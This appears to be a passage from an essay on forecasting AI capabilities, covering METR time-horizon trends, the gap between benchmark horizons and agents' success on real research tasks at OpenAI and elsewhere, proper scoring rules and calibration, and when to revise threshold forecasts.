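Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable grounds to expect very fast progress that year, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Such progress could have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, but METR's figure for GPT-5, released that month, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run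 average of about 210, so progress had sped up but without a sudden jump.

Todd's review covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and one advance in training can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. His misses are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to several. They justify a wide upper tail, but multiplying every future estimate by the size of these errors would assume that the acceleration will repeat.

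### From benchmarks to real work

An accurate forecast of a benchmark can still be badly wrong about the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated time horizons now greatly exceed what AI agents achieve inside the companies that build them. He compared 80% horizons, the task lengths that agents complete 80% of the time. For the same models, horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best model in September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying an estimate of about 12 minutes.

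The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how coding agents affect its research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's success rates for tasks of two lengths that researchers handed to agents. A task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in. Fitting the usual time-horizon curve to each month's two rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a rough check on Naam's claim.

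| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks (%) | 23 | 46 |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks (%) | 13 | 35 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It hardly grew in seven months, which supports his further claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the pace on METR's benchmark in 2025. So how fast progress on real work appears depends on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

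These estimates are fragile. Both 80% horizons are far shorter than the two task lengths in the data, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape over short tasks. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a workload contained only these two kinds of task and monitoring's share rose from 30% to 60%, average success would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

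One of the three objections that Naam's article replies to is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Researchers hand over work without knowing whether anyone could finish it, while benchmark designers can remove impossible tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October data would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes on the rest instead of 16. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold, so this objection could explain part of the gap but not all of it.

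Another objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. The conversion from index scores to horizons is uncertain at this range because few benchmark tasks are long enough to check it. Errors in the human completion times are too small to explain the gap by themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

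Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could have helped settle this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance was probably the main cause. In its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although agents had automated parts of it.

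Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an agent can reliably take over. It is weaker evidence about benchmark forecasts, which Todd scored, so the two reviews are compatible. One likely reason for the gap between benchmarks and real jobs is that developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which a program can't check in this way.

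A forecast about real work therefore needs another step, which has its own uncertainty. Suppose the benchmark horizon forecast for a given date is 20 hours, and past comparisons suggest that the horizon for completing real tasks reliably is 5 to 40 times shorter. The forecast for real work then ranges from half an hour to 4 hours, without accounting for error in the 20-hour figure.

### Scoring the forecast

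The Brier score works for yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether a model will pass the threshold. If p is the stated probability of passing, the score is (1 − p)² when the model passes and p² when it doesn't, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the model passes and 0.36 if it fails, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The forecast of accuracy needs a rule that scores the whole distribution. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result, and higher is better. In the worked example, a forecaster could replace the two cases with a single bell curve that has the same mean (42%) and standard deviation (23 points). The two-case forecast gives 2.3 times the bell curve's density to a result of 60%, and 3.7 times to a result of 15%. The bell curve scores better if the result is 42%, where its density is about 7 times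 higher, but the two-case forecaster considers that result very unlikely.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Fithian used a set of such rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons, testing each on results left out of the fit. Scoring a single number by its squared error would reward forecasters for giving the mean, which hides the two cases.

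The logarithmic score heavily penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong result, and a forecast that gave the actual result zero probability scores minus infinity. The continuous ranked probability score is less severe. It takes the Brier score of the forecast that the result will fall below a given cutoff and adds up these scores over all possible cutoffs. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error.

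A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration. Events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen, so Todd's estimate for the Millennium problem doesn't show by itself that he was badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts at 60%, about 12 should come true, but anything from 8 to 16 would be unremarkable.

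*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for testing calibration. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked and revised it. Short-term forecasts about many benchmarks would supply resolved forecasts faster than a few forecasts about distant events. A forecaster can also compare each result with the forecast from a simpler model, such as a straight line in log-odds, to see whether the threshold model improved the forecast.

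### When to revise the threshold

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observations will lead to a reassessment, and they warn that yearly reviews may be too slow. The obvious time to reassess a threshold forecast is when a more capable model is tested.

In the worked example, the forecaster expected a threshold around 186, with a standard deviation of 6. If capability in November 2027 were certain to be 188, the chance that the threshold lies below it would be 63%. If a model at 182 came out first and showed no gain, that would rule out thresholds below 182 and lower the chance to 51%. One negative result just short of the expected threshold should therefore lower the forecast moderately. A clear gain at 182 would be far more informative, because it would show that models at 188 are very likely past the threshold too.

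This calculation assumes that the test would have detected a gain if there was one. A model that ran out of tokens, did not use the method or answered in the wrong format gives little evidence about the threshold. The forecaster should rerun the test with a better prompt before lowering the estimate.

Faster progress than expected is another reason to revise a forecast, even if nothing new is known about the threshold. Cotra revised hers in March, less than two months after making it, when METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She based the revision on the model having already solved most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time, with ten months of the year still to come, rather than on the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, well above the 80th percentile of her old forecast.

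If a new method replaces the one in the forecast, the old threshold no longer applies, and the forecaster should estimate a new one from models tested with the new method. The earlier forecast should stay on record, unchanged and dated, so that someone can still score it.
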